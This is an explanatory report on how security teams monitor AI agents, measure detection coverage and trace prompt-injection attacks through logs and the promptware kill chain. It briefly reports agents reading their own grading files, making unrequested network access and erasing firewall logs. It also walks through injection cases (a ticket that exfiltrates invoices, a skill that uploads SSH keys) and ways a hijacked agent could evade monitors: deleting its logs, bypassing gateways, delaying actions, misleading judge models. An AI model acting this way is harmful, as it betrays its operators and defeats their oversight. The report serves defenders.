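# Detection coverage and its limits in security monitoring of AI agents

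## What monitoring an AI agent involves, and what coverage means

Detection coverage measures the share of potential attacks on an organisation that its security monitoring would detect. Security teams have long used it, often as a percentage, to judge how well they watch laptops, servers and networks. Many now need to measure it for AI agents, systems in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through other software. Agents answer support tickets, write and run code, and approve purchases. An attacker who takes control of one gains whatever access its owner gave it.

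In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and the cyber security agencies of Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to monitor an agent's internal processes as well as its inputs and outputs. A percentage can show how much such monitoring would catch only if the reader knows what the percentage counts.

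### How an agent works

Given a task, an agent's model picks an action, reads the result and repeats until it judges the task complete. Software called the harness passes the model its context, runs the actions it requests and writes the session log. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service whose session log is append-only and stored outside the harness, so it survives if the harness crashes.

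A tool call is an agent's request to an outside function, such as one that reads a file or sends an email. Many tool calls go through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Developers expose their data through MCP servers, and AI applications connect to those servers as clients (Anthropic, *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*). *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which describes the system Uber built to monitor its own agents, reports that one public marketplace listed more than 16,800 servers by 2025. Third parties or volunteers run many of these servers. An agent may also have memory, which is text it saves in one session, often as files, and reads again in a later one.

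Prompt injection works because all this material reaches the model as text. An attacker puts instructions where the agent will read them, worded so that the agent follows them. The attacker doesn't need a password or a flaw in the software. ASD gives the example of a phishing email that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

### An invented support agent

A hypothetical company has an agent on its support desk. The agent reads customer tickets, searches internal documents, keeps memory between sessions, runs scripts to diagnose faults, and sends email. Anyone can open a ticket, so anyone can write text that the agent will read.

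Suppose an attacker opens a ticket about a late delivery and adds a paragraph telling the agent to find another customer's invoice and email it to an outside address. If the agent complies, it reads the ticket, searches the document store and sends a message, as it does for every legitimate ticket. The attacker could instead ask the agent to save the instruction to memory, and the agent might carry it out the following week in a session opened by a different customer.

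A real deployment like this could also fail through a compromised component. ASD describes a scenario in which the owner of a ticket-handling agent adds a third-party scheduling component without properly reviewing its privileges. An attacker compromises the component, and the agent keeps relying on permission checks it made at start-up. The attacker can then use account-management functions and move on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

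### From telemetry to alert

Security monitoring starts with telemetry, which is all the records a system produces about its own activity that defenders can search. For the invented support agent, these include the harness's session log, the mail server's log and the operating system's record of the scripts that ran. These sources record different things. Conventional endpoint tools, for instance, log that an agent wrote a file, but Li and colleagues point out that they don't record the prompt or the reasoning that led to it.

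Detection rules then search the telemetry. Each rule is a written condition that raises an alert when the records meet it. An analyst decides whether the alert points to a real problem and what to do. For example, a rule for the support agent might raise an alert whenever the agent emails an address that does not belong to the customer who opened the ticket.

Defenders share a vocabulary for this work. ATT&CK, a catalogue of attacker behaviour from the American non-profit MITRE, is arranged by tactics (what the attacker wants, such as stealing data) and techniques (ways of getting it). MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) is its counterpart for attacks on AI systems. Sigma is an open format for detection rules, which defenders can convert into the query languages of many log-search products. Its home project, SigmaHQ, offers more than 3,000 rules.

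Some detectors use language models to assess an agent's activity, rather than only matching fixed conditions. Uber's system collects user prompts, the agent's reasoning, its MCP tool calls and the configuration of its environment. A fast language model screens every session, and a slower one investigates the suspicious ones, with access to tool source code, company policies and threat intelligence. Li and colleagues report that the system runs on more than 7,200 machines and processes over 10,000 agent sessions a day.

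### Five conditions for detection

Monitoring stops an attack, or limits its damage, only if five conditions all hold. The table applies them to the stolen invoice in the invented deployment.

| Condition | What "we cover this attack" means if only this condition is in view | The invented support agent |
|---|---|---|
| The attack leaves a trace | Some system could show it | The mail server handles the outgoing message |
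| Telemetry records the trace | The data is there to search | The mail log keeps the recipient's address and reaches the search system |
| A rule matches the record | An alert would fire | A rule compares the recipient with the customer on the ticket |
| The alert stands out from false alarms | An analyst would take it seriously | Honest tickets seldom lead to email to a stranger |
| Someone acts in time | The defender would prevent or limit the harm | An analyst or an automatic hold stops the message before it leaves |

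Each condition depends on the ones before it, so their probabilities multiply. If each of the five held in 90% of the cases where the earlier ones held, five teams responsible for one condition each could all accurately report 90%, but the defender would act in time against about 59% of attacks (0.9⁵).

Each condition fails in real cases. An attacker can do much of the preparation without touching the defender's systems, so no rule the defender writes will detect that work. For example, MITRE lists reading a company's technical blog as a reconnaissance technique and notes that attackers can do some of their staging offline.

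Recording can also fail for mundane reasons. In *You Can't Detect What You Can't See*, security practitioner Nick Mitropoulos describes a German client whose monitoring team was blamed for missing activity on machines whose logs the client had never forwarded. Another analyst spent hours searching a web proxy's logs for file hashes, which those logs do not contain. An agent may also destroy the record. In one of ASD's scenarios, an insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both.

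Rich telemetry does not guarantee that a detector will recognise an attack. Uber's system had access to prompts, reasoning and tool calls, but on a benchmark of 302 tasks it flagged only 28 of 42 attacks, including just one of five in the permission abuse category. When Li and colleagues removed the faster screening stage and sent every session to the slower model, the share of attacks caught rose from 67% to about 80%. The change also increased false alarms from zero to two and raised the cost per task by 29%, so the gain on the third condition came with some loss on the fourth.

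That fourth condition is hard to meet because malicious and ordinary activity can look the same. *Context to Confidence* (Cunningham and Feffer, 2026) defines an "ambiguous technique" as an ATT&CK technique whose observable traces are not enough to show intent. Agents make the problem worse because a hijacked agent acts under its own valid identity. ASD describes an attacker who modifies contracts and approves payments through a procurement agent while the audit logs look legitimate.

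Monitoring can detect a problem too late to prevent harm. Uber's system found hundreds of passwords, keys and other credentials that sessions had sent outside the company, but often only after the exposure had happened. Its sensor collects data once an hour, and there were soon more alerts than staff could review by hand. The company added a check that blocks a prompt containing a credential before it reaches the agent. Of 212 credentials that this check flagged, 206 were real. The check works because credentials have recognisable patterns, but Li and colleagues say that such simple checks fail on attacks that require reasoning about what a tool does. For those attacks, a person or an automatic control must be able to intervene mid-task. In a notice of 24 July, ASD (2026) recommends monitoring mechanisms that include the means to interrupt or halt an agent.

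Because there are five conditions, the word "covered" is easy to misread. Teams often map their coverage onto ATT&CK, whose October 2026 version lists 227 techniques for enterprise systems, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). DeTT&CT, a common open-source tool, draws a heat map of these techniques. Mitropoulos describes starting with login records alone and then adding records of process creation, which coloured in dozens more techniques even though nobody had written a new rule. The colours showed where telemetry existed, which is the second condition, but a manager could easily take them for the third. DeTT&CT itself scores visibility from 0 to 4 and the quality of detection logic from −1 to 5, on separate scales. The confusion arises when someone merges the two into a single percentage, or counts a technique as covered because one rule carries its label.

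### Recall, precision and the false-positive rate

Three measures describe how well a detector performs. Recall is the share of attacks that raise an alert. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless sessions that raise one. Precision is the share of alerts that are real attacks.

Uber's benchmark contains 42 attacks and 260 harmless tasks. ALRPHFS, a rival detector that Li and colleagues tested on it, flagged 17 of the attacks and 34 of the harmless tasks. Its recall was 40% (17/42), its false-positive rate was 13% (34/260), and its precision was 33% (17/51).

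Recall and the false-positive rate are properties of the detector on a given kind of traffic. Precision depends as well on how common attacks are. Write r for recall, f for the false-positive rate and p for the share of sessions that are attacks. Out of N sessions, pN are attacks and rpN of them raise an alert. The other (1 − p)N sessions are harmless, and f(1 − p)N of them raise an alert too. Dividing the real alerts by all the alerts, N cancels:

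precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

Suppose the invented support agent handles 10,000 sessions a month, of which ten are attacks, and its monitoring has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Analysts would receive eight real alerts and about 100 false ones, a precision of 7%. Raising recall to 100% would increase precision only to 9%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would increase it to 44%. When attacks are rare, harmless sessions far outnumber them, so precision depends mostly on the false-positive rate.

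*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) derived the same formula for computer networks and applied it to a small office that produces a million log records a day, of which 20 belong to intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, but studies of operators in power stations and paper mills and on ships suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm even when well under half of its warnings are false.

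Precision tends to be higher on benchmarks than in ordinary traffic, because benchmarks contain a far larger share of attacks. Attacks make up 14% of the tasks in Uber's benchmark. If they made up 0.1% and ALRPHFS kept the same recall and false-positive rate, only about one in 320 of its alerts would be a real attack. Uber's own detector had 100% precision on the benchmark because it raised no false alarms, but 260 harmless tasks are too few to establish that its false-positive rate is very low. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions would have about a 7% chance of flagging none of the 260. If attacks made up 0.1% of sessions, that 1% false-positive rate would lower precision to roughly 6%.

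In production, analysts at Uber judged 34% of the alerts to be real and 49% to be false. The remaining 17% were correct detections of harmless activity, mostly the company's own security testing. Li and colleagues attribute the false alarms largely to long, complicated sessions, such as analyzing a large codebase, which the system passed to a human out of caution.

Those production figures can be used to calculate precision but not recall, because analysts can label every alert they receive but have no list of the attacks that raised no alert. Recall therefore has to be measured in tests where the defender knows which sessions are attacks, and the result holds only for attacks that resemble the ones in the test. Recall also covers only the first three conditions, because an attack counts as detected once an alert fires, even if the analyst dismisses the alert or reads it a day after the invoice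 was sent.

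## What each log source records and leaves out

Detection rules can search only what some system has recorded, and no single system records everything an agent does. Suppose an AI support agent runs a script to diagnose a customer's technical problem. The harness logs the command. The operating system can log the files the script opens and the connections it makes. The company's network equipment logs the destinations, and if the script calls a cloud service, that service logs which account made the request.

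A system log can show that a process opened an invoice, but it does not contain the ticket that led the agent to open it. The agent's trajectory, its own log of reasoning, actions and tool results, contains the ticket and the command that ran a script, but not the files the script opened. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls this separation of intent from action a "semantic gap". Collecting both records closes this gap only if the defender can match each request to the system events it caused.

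### The agent's trajectory

The trajectory is the best evidence of why an agent acted. It records, in order, the user's request, the text the agent read, the model's reasoning and each tool call with its result. Li and colleagues describe a user who asks for a ticket summary and an agent that then reads login keys and makes a web request. Either action could be legitimate in another session, but they look suspicious here because neither has anything to do with summarising a ticket.

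A trajectory records nothing smaller than a single action, so it can leave out much of what that action does. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent's trajectory with the operating system's record of the same run, in which the agent had to find fabricated entries in a bibliography. At one point the agent ran a few lines of code it had written, which the trajectory lists as one action. The system record shows that the code connected 35 times to Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, to look up seven titles.

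That activity was harmless, but the same gap can hide a theft. Bühler and colleagues describe a malicious variant of the task's skill (a folder of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of work). The variant adds an instruction to run a script that supposedly refreshes a cache. The script uploads the user's private SSH keys, which allow logins to other machines, and then performs the check the user expects. The trajectory contains one successful command, while the system record contains a process that opened the private key file and connected to an outside server.

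Some model providers also return the reasoning in encrypted form, which leaves the defender with actions and no stated reasons.

A hijacked model can write misleading reasoning, but it has less control over the list of its tool calls, which the harness writes. Many coding agents run with their user's privileges and keep their session logs on the user's machine, so a hijacked agent that can run commands could also edit or delete its own log. Bühler and colleagues regard the trajectory as evidence only as far as the agent cooperates, which fits these agents well. Their view seems too strong where an intact harness sends each call to storage that the agent cannot reach, as Anthropic's hosted service is designed to do.

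### A gateway between the agent and its tools

A gateway is a server that sits between an agent and its tools and passes each call on. It can record the tool's name, the arguments and the response in a log that the agent can't access. *ChainWatch* (Narayan, Jyoti and Singh, 2026) proposes a gateway for MCP that needs no change to the model, the application or the tool servers. It is meant to detect attacks in which no single call looks wrong. For example, an agent with banking tools might check a balance, list the payees, add a payee and transfer money. With all four calls in one log, a rule could flag the sequence. The design is still only a specification. The paper traces it through five attack scenarios on paper, so it reports no detection rate.

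A gateway can also record the tool descriptions that servers send to the agent. A server can change a description after the user has approved the tool, and Narayan and colleagues point out that MCP clients have no built-in way to detect this. Servers can announce changes to their tool lists, but a malicious server need not. A gateway that stores a hash (a short fingerprint) of each description would still record the change.

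A gateway logs only the traffic that passes through it. If the support agent's diagnostic script posts an invoice straight to a website, the gateway does not record the upload. Some MCP servers run on the same machine as the agent and exchange messages with it through local input and output channels, so their traffic never crosses the network and the gateway misses it too. A gateway that handles only tool traffic also does not record the customer's ticket or the model's reasoning. A hijacked agent cannot edit the gateway's log, but it can avoid creating an entry by using another route, unless the company blocks every other route.

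### What the MCP specification requires

The current Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification is dated 28 July 2026, and the next release is planned for 30 March 2027 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Its section on tool calls, *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), requires servers to validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise outputs ("MUST"), but only recommends that clients log tool usage for audit purposes ("SHOULD"). A client that keeps no record of its tool calls still complies, so a defender cannot assume that agents using MCP have an audit log.

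MCP has a feature called Logging, which lets a server send the client messages about its own operation (Model Context Protocol, *Logging*, 2026). The server may send them only for requests that ask for them, and the client may discard them. Because the server writes the messages, a malicious server would control the evidence about its own behavior. The July release deprecated the feature, though it will keep working for at least twelve months. The project advises developers to instead write to the standard error stream or use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does.

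According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the same release requires requests sent over HTTP to carry the method and the tool name in their headers, the short labelled fields that precede the body of a message. A gateway can now log those names, or refuse a call because of them, without reading the body. The arguments normally stay in the body, so a gateway usually still has to read it to apply a rule about the recipient of an email.

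The release also removed the protocol's session identifier. Model Context Protocol (2026) explains that any request can now go to any copy of a server, which makes large services easier to run. But the protocol itself no longer links the call that fetched an invoice to the call that emailed it. ChainWatch's rules are meant to examine a sliding window of ten calls from one session, so its gateway would need another way to group them. The specification now documents how clients can attach OpenTelemetry's trace identifiers, which link records of the same operation across systems. A company that controls its agents' harness can add these identifiers to every call. Without them, it would have to group calls by credentials, timing or the client's description of itself, which might mix up calls from different tickets when a busy support agent handles several at once under one account.

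### Gateway or endpoint sensor

Uber considered a gateway but chose to collect data from employees' machines instead. Its sensor reads the session files of the coding tools Cursor, Cline and Claude Code. It reassembles each session from the scattered entries and adds details of the machine's MCP configuration and installed software packages. Each run takes 0.182 seconds on average.

Li and colleagues concede that a gateway is easier to implement, but they give three reasons against it. It requires changes to the applications that run the agents. It does not work with streaming responses, in which the model's answer arrives piece by piece. It also misses some information, because a tool call does not include the originating prompt, the reasoning or the state of the machine. They suggest that MCP could carry the prompt and the reasoning in a new "Context/Intent" field. The changes listed for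 MCP's July release, which came out after their paper, do not include such a field.

Of these reasons, missing context holds up best. Streaming looks like a solvable engineering problem, at least for a tool that only records, since AgentSight intercepts streamed responses on the machine and reassembles them. Whether applications need to be changed depends on who runs them. Uber had to monitor commercial coding tools on thousands of laptops, whereas the company with the hypothetical support agent runs its own harness and could send every call through a gateway with the ticket number attached.

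A gateway's main advantage is speed. It receives a call before the tool does, so it can hold the call while a rule checks it. Uber's sensor collects local files hourly, so the first record of an attack can wait up to an hour before any detector can examine it. The average wait is half an hour if an attack is equally likely to start at any minute. During that wait, a hijacked agent with access to the files could alter them.

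Uber's check for credentials in prompts avoids this delay because it runs inside the agents' loop. It relies on "hooks", which Cursor and Claude Code introduced in late 2025. A hook runs an outside program at a set point in the loop, such as just before the agent sends a prompt, and that program can inspect, change or block the data. Uber uses the sensor for later investigation. Both methods depend on the agent tool's maker, because the sensor needs files it can parse and the blocking needs a hook at the right point.

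### Framework records of retrieval and memory

Developers often build agents with a framework, a software library such as LangChain or AutoGen that assembles prompts and manages tools. A framework can record steps that never become MCP calls, including searches of a document store, the passages they returned, and the memory entries the agent read or wrote. For the support agent, these records could show that text saved during one customer's session entered a prompt in another's, but only if each memory entry includes the identifier of the session that wrote it.

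A retrieval record shows that a passage reached the model, but not that the passage changed what the model did. Framework records cover only what the framework carries out. If the agent's memory is a folder of ordinary files and a script edits one of them, the framework has no memory operation to log. Zheng and colleagues note more generally that a single shell command bypasses this kind of instrumentation, and that the instrumentation needs constant updates as frameworks change. A compromised agent can therefore influence these records by choosing what it saves and by working around the framework.

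OpenTelemetry offers a common format that describes activity as spans, each a timed record of one operation, and links related spans into a trace. Its attribute list for generative AI includes fields for the system instructions, the arguments of a tool call and its result. A defender still has to check whether the software fills those fields.

Traces leave out message content by default. According to TrueFoundry, an AI infrastructure vendor, the current conventions allow an event to carry the chat history, inputs and outputs, but developers must opt in, and not every programming language supports it yet. A default trace could show that the support agent called a model at 10:42 without showing the ticket text that hijacked it. The default makes sense for privacy, because customers put personal details in tickets. Uber does collect prompts. It tries to redact secrets automatically, allows only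 security staff to access the data and keeps it for 13 months.

The conventions are also unsettled. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* has the status "Development", and the project has since moved the work to a separate repository. Software that follows version 1.36.0 or earlier should keep producing the old format unless a developer switches it. Two agents in the same company may therefore use different field names, and a rule written for one format can fail to match the other without producing an error.

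Even software that traces every message may leave out the evidence a detection rule needs. According to the documentation for Model Context Protocol's Python toolkit, servers built with it trace every message through OpenTelemetry by default, recording each request, how long it took and whether it failed. An engineer can use that record to find a slow tool, but to detect the theft of an invoice, an analyst would also need to know which document the agent requested and where the agent sent it.

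### Operating-system events

Programs use system calls to have the kernel, the core of the operating system, open files, start other programs and connect to the network. A monitor that records these calls captures the actions of scripts an agent launches as well as the agent's own, and it does not rely on the agent's report of what it did.

Bühler and colleagues tested how far these records can go without any knowledge of the agent's prompts. Their system, AgentSpy, runs an agent in a small virtual machine and records the system calls of every process that the agent starts. For security, it applies fixed rules that examine one system call at a time. A rule raises an alert when a process does one of the following:

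- reads credentials or other secrets
- changes or deletes files outside the agent's workspace
- runs a program from an untrusted location, or gains extra privileges
- contacts a host that is not on the task's allow list

The attacks came from Skill-Inject, a benchmark that pairs ordinary tasks with skills containing a malicious instruction. Bühler and colleagues took one case from each of five categories: data exfiltration, data destruction, denial of service, malware and backdoors. Each instruction directs the agent to a script that carries out the attack. The researchers ran each task five times with the instruction and five times without it, for 50 runs in all. The agent was OpenAI's Codex harness with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model that had proved easy to attack this way in earlier tests.

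The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs that contained the instruction. AgentSpy detected 14 of the 18, a recall of 78%, and raised no alert in the other 32 runs.

All four misses involved the backdoor. Its script adds an address belonging to the attacker to the settings of Git, the version-control software that programmers use to store and share code. Git can then send copies of the code to that address, which is called a "remote". The change stays inside the workspace, where the rules permit writing, and causes no network traffic. It does harm only if the agent later sends code to the remote, which never happened in the test. AgentSpy's network rule could raise an alert at that point, but the alert might come in a different session and after the upload had begun.

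The 78% therefore combines perfect detection in four categories with none in the fifth. A different mix of attacks would have produced a different figure, and a single case represents each category. The misses came more from the choice of rules than from the telemetry, since Bühler and colleagues suggest that a custom rule could flag any new remote in a task that has no reason to add one. The rule would have to depend on the task, because adding a remote is normal in many programming tasks.

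As with Uber's benchmark, the absence of false alarms is weak evidence. Rules that wrongly flagged 5% of harmless runs would have about a 19% chance of flagging none of 32 independent runs, and these runs repeated only five tasks. The tasks also suited the rules, because ordinary work stayed inside one folder and needed little network access beyond the model provider. The support agent's scripts might contact many services while diagnosing faults, and each service would have to be on the allow list.

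System records can reveal behavior that ordinary tests miss. In a separate part of the study, Bühler and colleagues ran three other models on 77 tasks and examined the 88 model-task combinations in which all three attempts passed the tests. In 16 of them, at least one attempt included activity unrelated to the task, most often unrequested network access. In six, the agent had read the files used to grade it. When the two researchers judging the runs could not tell an agent's intent from the system record, they consulted the trajectory. Zheng and colleagues describe this gap in system records.

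System records also have limits. If the support agent sends email through a tool on another company's server, the local kernel can record the connection to that server but not the message's final recipient. A system call that opens a key file, followed by a connection, suggests an upload but doesn't show which bytes left the machine. Persuasive text cannot stop the kernel from logging a call, but an agent with administrator rights could switch off the recorder or delete its files. AgentSpy assumes that the operating system is trustworthy. It also lets attacks run to completion inside its virtual machine, so it is suitable for auditing a skill before use but not for protecting a live service.

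The slowdown from monitoring appears to be a smaller obstacle. Bühler and colleagues found no significant slowdown in 12 comparisons, each with ten monitored and ten unmonitored runs. But the time an agent takes varies so much from run to run that so few runs could have revealed only a large slowdown.

### Linking model messages to system events

Zheng and colleagues built AgentSight to link the messages between an agent and its model to the agent's actions on its machine. It runs on that machine and uses eBPF, a Linux feature that lets small, verified programs run inside the kernel. One program attaches to the functions that encrypt and decrypt network traffic, where it can copy the agent's messages to and from the model as plain text. Another records which programs start, which files they open and which hosts they contact. It discards events from processes that do not descend from the agent.

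AgentSight then looks for links between a message and the events that follow it, using three clues:

- **Ancestry:** the process that acted descends from the agent.
- **Timing:** the action came within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after the model's response.
- **Matching text:** a filename, web address or command in the response reappears in a system call.

A second language model reads the linked trace and judges whether the agent's actions fit its task.

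In their security test, Zheng and colleagues asked a coding agent to download and build a software project. The project's README pointed to a web page with hidden instructions, which led the agent to send the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. The instructions disguised the command as a build step. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37. The second model reported an attack with high confidence because the agent's actions did not fit its stated goal.

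A rule on system calls alone might have caught the connection to an unknown server, but an analyst could not have learned from it how the connection came about. With AgentSight's trace, the analyst can follow the connection back to the page that contained the instructions. This is one successful detection, however, and Zheng and colleagues report neither a recall nor a false-positive rate.

An attacker might also evade the linking method by having the agent schedule a job for the next day. The timing clue would no longer apply, and the system's scheduler, rather than the agent, would start the process. If the agent encrypted its traffic with a library AgentSight does not monitor, there would be no messages to match to the system events. The second model must also read text that the attacker wrote, which Bühler and colleagues warn can mislead a model acting as judge. They chose fixed rules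 partly for that reason.

Zheng and colleagues measured an average slowdown of 2.9% across three programming tasks, with three runs in each condition. That figure is uncertain because run times can vary widely. In AgentSpy's timing tests, the standard deviation for a single task ranged from 7% to 85% of the median. With that much variation, a 3% slowdown is barely distinguishable from none in a handful of runs.

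### Identity, cloud and network logs

The systems around an agent keep their own logs, which the agent usually cannot access. Identity logs record which account signed in, when and from where. Cloud audit logs record the operations each account requested. Network logs record the destinations, times and volumes of traffic. In the case of the stolen invoice, the mail server's log is the strongest evidence that the message was sent, regardless of what the trajectory contains.

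Cloud service logs seldom record why an action was taken, and they may not show whether an agent or a person took it. An agent typically acts with its user's privileges, so an employee and a hijacked agent on the same account can leave identical entries. Giving each agent its own account distinguishes the two, but the log still doesn't record what prompted the action, such as a ticket. To link the action to the ticket, the harness has to attach a session identifier that the cloud service also records, or an analyst has to match the entries by time.

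Network logs are useful when an agent sends data somewhere unexpected. Bühler and colleagues describe two cases that OpenAI disclosed in 2026, neither of which they attribute to an attacker. In one, an agent uploaded data to a public paste site to get a web address that its browser tool could cite. In the other, agents that could not read each other's files passed a spreadsheet through a public file-hosting service. A network log would normally record the connection to each site. Encryption would hide the contents unless the company decrypts its outgoing traffic, so the log alone could not show whether the agent had sent confidential data or fetched a harmless page.

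A compromised agent usually cannot rewrite these logs, but it can make its activity look routine by using permitted accounts and familiar destinations. An agent with administrator rights may be able to tamper with the logs themselves, as in ASD's scenario, where a software-update agent erased firewall logs.

### Comparing the sources

The last column of the table covers the case where an attacker controls what the model does, but the harness and the other systems still work as designed.

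| Source | What it records | What it cannot show | Could a compromised agent influence it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | Prompts, text the agent read, reasoning, tool calls and results | Files and connections inside a script; reasoning that the provider encrypts | Yes, through the reasoning; it could also edit or delete a log on its own machine |
| Gateway | Tool names, arguments, responses and tool descriptions | Actions that bypass the gateway; usually the prompt and reasoning | It can take another route, but cannot normally edit the log |
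| Framework records | Searches, retrieved passages, and memory reads and writes | Whether a passage changed the agent's behaviour; actions outside the framework; message content, unless developers opt in | Yes, by choosing what to save or by editing memory files directly |
| Operating-system events | Programs started, files opened and hosts contacted, including by scripts | The request behind an action; what a remote tool does | Not without administrator rights, which could let it stop the recorder |
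| Identity and cloud logs | Accounts, sign-ins and requested operations | The ticket or prompt; whether a person or an agent used a shared account | It can act under a valid identity; with administrator rights, it may be able to disable logging |
| Network logs | Destinations, times and volumes of traffic | Encrypted contents; the reason for a connection | It can use familiar destinations, but cannot normally edit the log |

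## Which stages of an attack can be observed

An attack on an agent usually takes several steps, and each step can appear in different logs. For example, an injected support ticket appears first in the ticket system and then in the agent's trajectory, and the mail server finally logs the email that carries the stolen invoice out. A defender who knows which steps leave a record can work out how early an alert could come and which parts of the attack no rule will detect.

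### The promptware kill chain

Security teams call the ordered steps of an attack a kill chain. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to prompt injection. It uses "promptware" to mean text, images or audio that make a language model act maliciously with the permissions of the application around it. The seven stages it identifies are initial access, privilege escalation, reconnaissance, persistence, command and control, lateral movement, and actions on objective.

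Attacks do not always follow the stages in order. Brodt and colleagues say that attackers may skip stages, merge them or carry them out at the same time, and *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) also warns against forcing attacks into a fixed sequence.

Brodt and colleagues reviewed 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026 and recorded the stages that each attack reached. Their abstract reports at least 21 attacks with four or more stages, but their introduction reports at least 15. The 15 are only the attacks from 2025 and 2026. Their incident table supports a total of 22, with 13 attacks reaching four stages and nine reaching five. No attack reached six stages.

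All 36 attacks include initial access and an action on objective, and 33 include privilege escalation. Persistence appears in 17, lateral movement in 11, command and control in two, and reconnaissance in one. Fourteen attacks have only two or three stages and include none of these four, so a monitoring team that waited for persistence or lateral movement would have missed them.

These figures describe published attacks, many of which researchers staged to demonstrate a weakness, so they cannot be used to estimate how often criminals reach each stage. None of the three attacks from 2023 had four or more stages, compared with 15 of the 21 from 2025–2026, but part of that rise may reflect researchers' growing interest in longer attacks.

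### Preparation outside the defender's systems

Before the first of the seven stages, an attacker has to write the malicious text and may test it. *Blocking at the Boundary* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an attacker can run a similar agent on a similar task and revise the text until it works. All of this can happen on the attacker's own machines, so the company in the invented support-agent example receives only the finished ticket.

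Some preparation leaves public traces, but they are hard to recognize as part of an attack at the time. In early 2026 an attacker targeted Cline, the maker of an AI coding tool. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) reports that the attacker copied Cline's public code repository twelve minutes before submitting the injected text. Developers copy public repositories all the time, so the record of this copy became useful only after investigators knew which account to examine.

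Research on conventional attacks also suggests that defenders have little data about preparation. In *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats*, Rahi, Siddika and colleagues (2026) studied 333 ATT&CK techniques used against healthcare organisations and counted the data sources (kinds of record) that MITRE listed as useful for detecting each one. The average was 0.67 for reconnaissance, 1.59 for resource development (such as obtaining tools and web domains) and 5.0 for exfiltration, the removal of data. In ATT&CK, reconnaissance means gathering information to plan an attack, so it belongs mostly to preparation, whereas Brodt and colleagues use the word for a stage after entry.

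The count is not a detection rate, because an organisation may not collect the sources that MITRE lists or have rules to search them. For example, Rahi and colleagues list six data sources but no Sigma rule for web shells, which are scripts that let an attacker run commands on a web server. For the Windows command shell, they list only two data sources but an existing rule. A single source can also be enough to detect an attack, as when a mail log contains the address that received a stolen invoice.

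Rahi and colleagues' count also relies on the data sources in version 15.1 of ATT&CK. MITRE deprecated data sources in October 2025, when it introduced "detection strategies" and "analytics" in version 18. The low figure for reconnaissance is still plausible, because an attacker's earliest moves leave the fewest traces. It is a reason to warn defenders about where they lack data, but it can't be used to estimate how many attacks they miss.

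### Entry and escalation

Initial access begins when the attacker plants the text and ends when the text enters the model's context. The support company's ticket system stores the text on arrival, and the trajectory can store it again when the agent reads it. If the text came from a web page, the page's owner could change it later, and the trajectory might hold the only copy. In that case, the defender needs a log that keeps message content. Brodt and colleagues point out that instructions can also arrive in images or audio, so a text-only log could miss instructions in a customer's screenshot.

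Malicious tickets can resemble honest ones because both contain requests. An honest customer might ask the agent to send an invoice to an accountant whose address the company has never seen. A rule that looks for requests to email documents would flag this request as well as an attacker's.

Privilege escalation is harder to observe. In a conventional attack, it often means gaining a more powerful account, which identity logs can record. Brodt and colleagues use the term for jailbreaking, which gets a model to do something it was trained or instructed to refuse. A jailbreak doesn't change the agent's account or permissions, and no system event records it. The trajectory may contain the text that caused the jailbreak and reasoning that justifies an exception. If the provider encrypts the reasoning, the defender may have to infer the jailbreak from the agent's next action.

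Some attacks don't need the jailbreak stage. Brodt and colleagues say that initial access may be enough when the attacker asks for something the model would do anyway. The support agent already searches documents and sends email, so it might send the invoice without a jailbreak.

### Reconnaissance and persistence

In promptware, the model carries out reconnaissance by following instructions in the injected text. It finds out which files, tools and other agents it can reach, and the next steps of the attack depend on what it finds. Attackers who already know their target can skip this stage, which may explain why only one of the 36 attacks includes it.

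If the agent lists a folder or opens a file to find this information, the trajectory or a gateway can record the call. But the harness often gives the model a list of its tools at the start of a session, so the model can identify useful tools without making a call. Only readable reasoning would then reveal that it had done so. The calls are also ambiguous. *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (2026) gives the example of an agent reading a file, which could be legitimate data analysis or reconnaissance.

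Persistence means that the malicious instructions survive beyond one use of the model. Brodt and colleagues distinguish two forms:

- **Retrieval-dependent:** The text waits in a document, email or calendar entry until a search brings it back into the model's context.
- **Retrieval-independent:** The text sits in the agent's long-term memory, which the application adds to every later session.

Saving an instruction to an agent's memory involves a write that a framework can log. An instruction injected in a ticket can persist in a searchable archive without a memory write, because the ticket system saves the ticket as usual. A rule that examines only memory writes would miss it. The defender would need a retrieval record to learn that a later session had read the ticket.

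Both forms can look like ordinary work. Support agents save customers' preferences and consult old tickets, so even with a complete record, an analyst may not be able to tell which saved sentence is malicious.

### Remote control, spread and harm

Command and control lets the attacker change the instructions after the initial compromise. It requires persistence and an application that fetches text from the internet. Brodt and colleagues found two examples that worked through prompts alone. In October 2024, a researcher planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory that made it check GitHub repeatedly for new commands. In January 2026, the Reprompt attack made Microsoft Copilot fetch new prompts from an attacker's server.

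A network log could show an agent returning to the same address, and the trajectory could contain the text it fetched. Neither is conclusive, because many agents visit GitHub for legitimate reasons. If the model provider runs the browsing tool on its own servers, the customer's network log does not record the visit. Several other attacks used the agent to install conventional malware, which then handled the remote control. Ordinary endpoint and network monitoring is useful in those cases.

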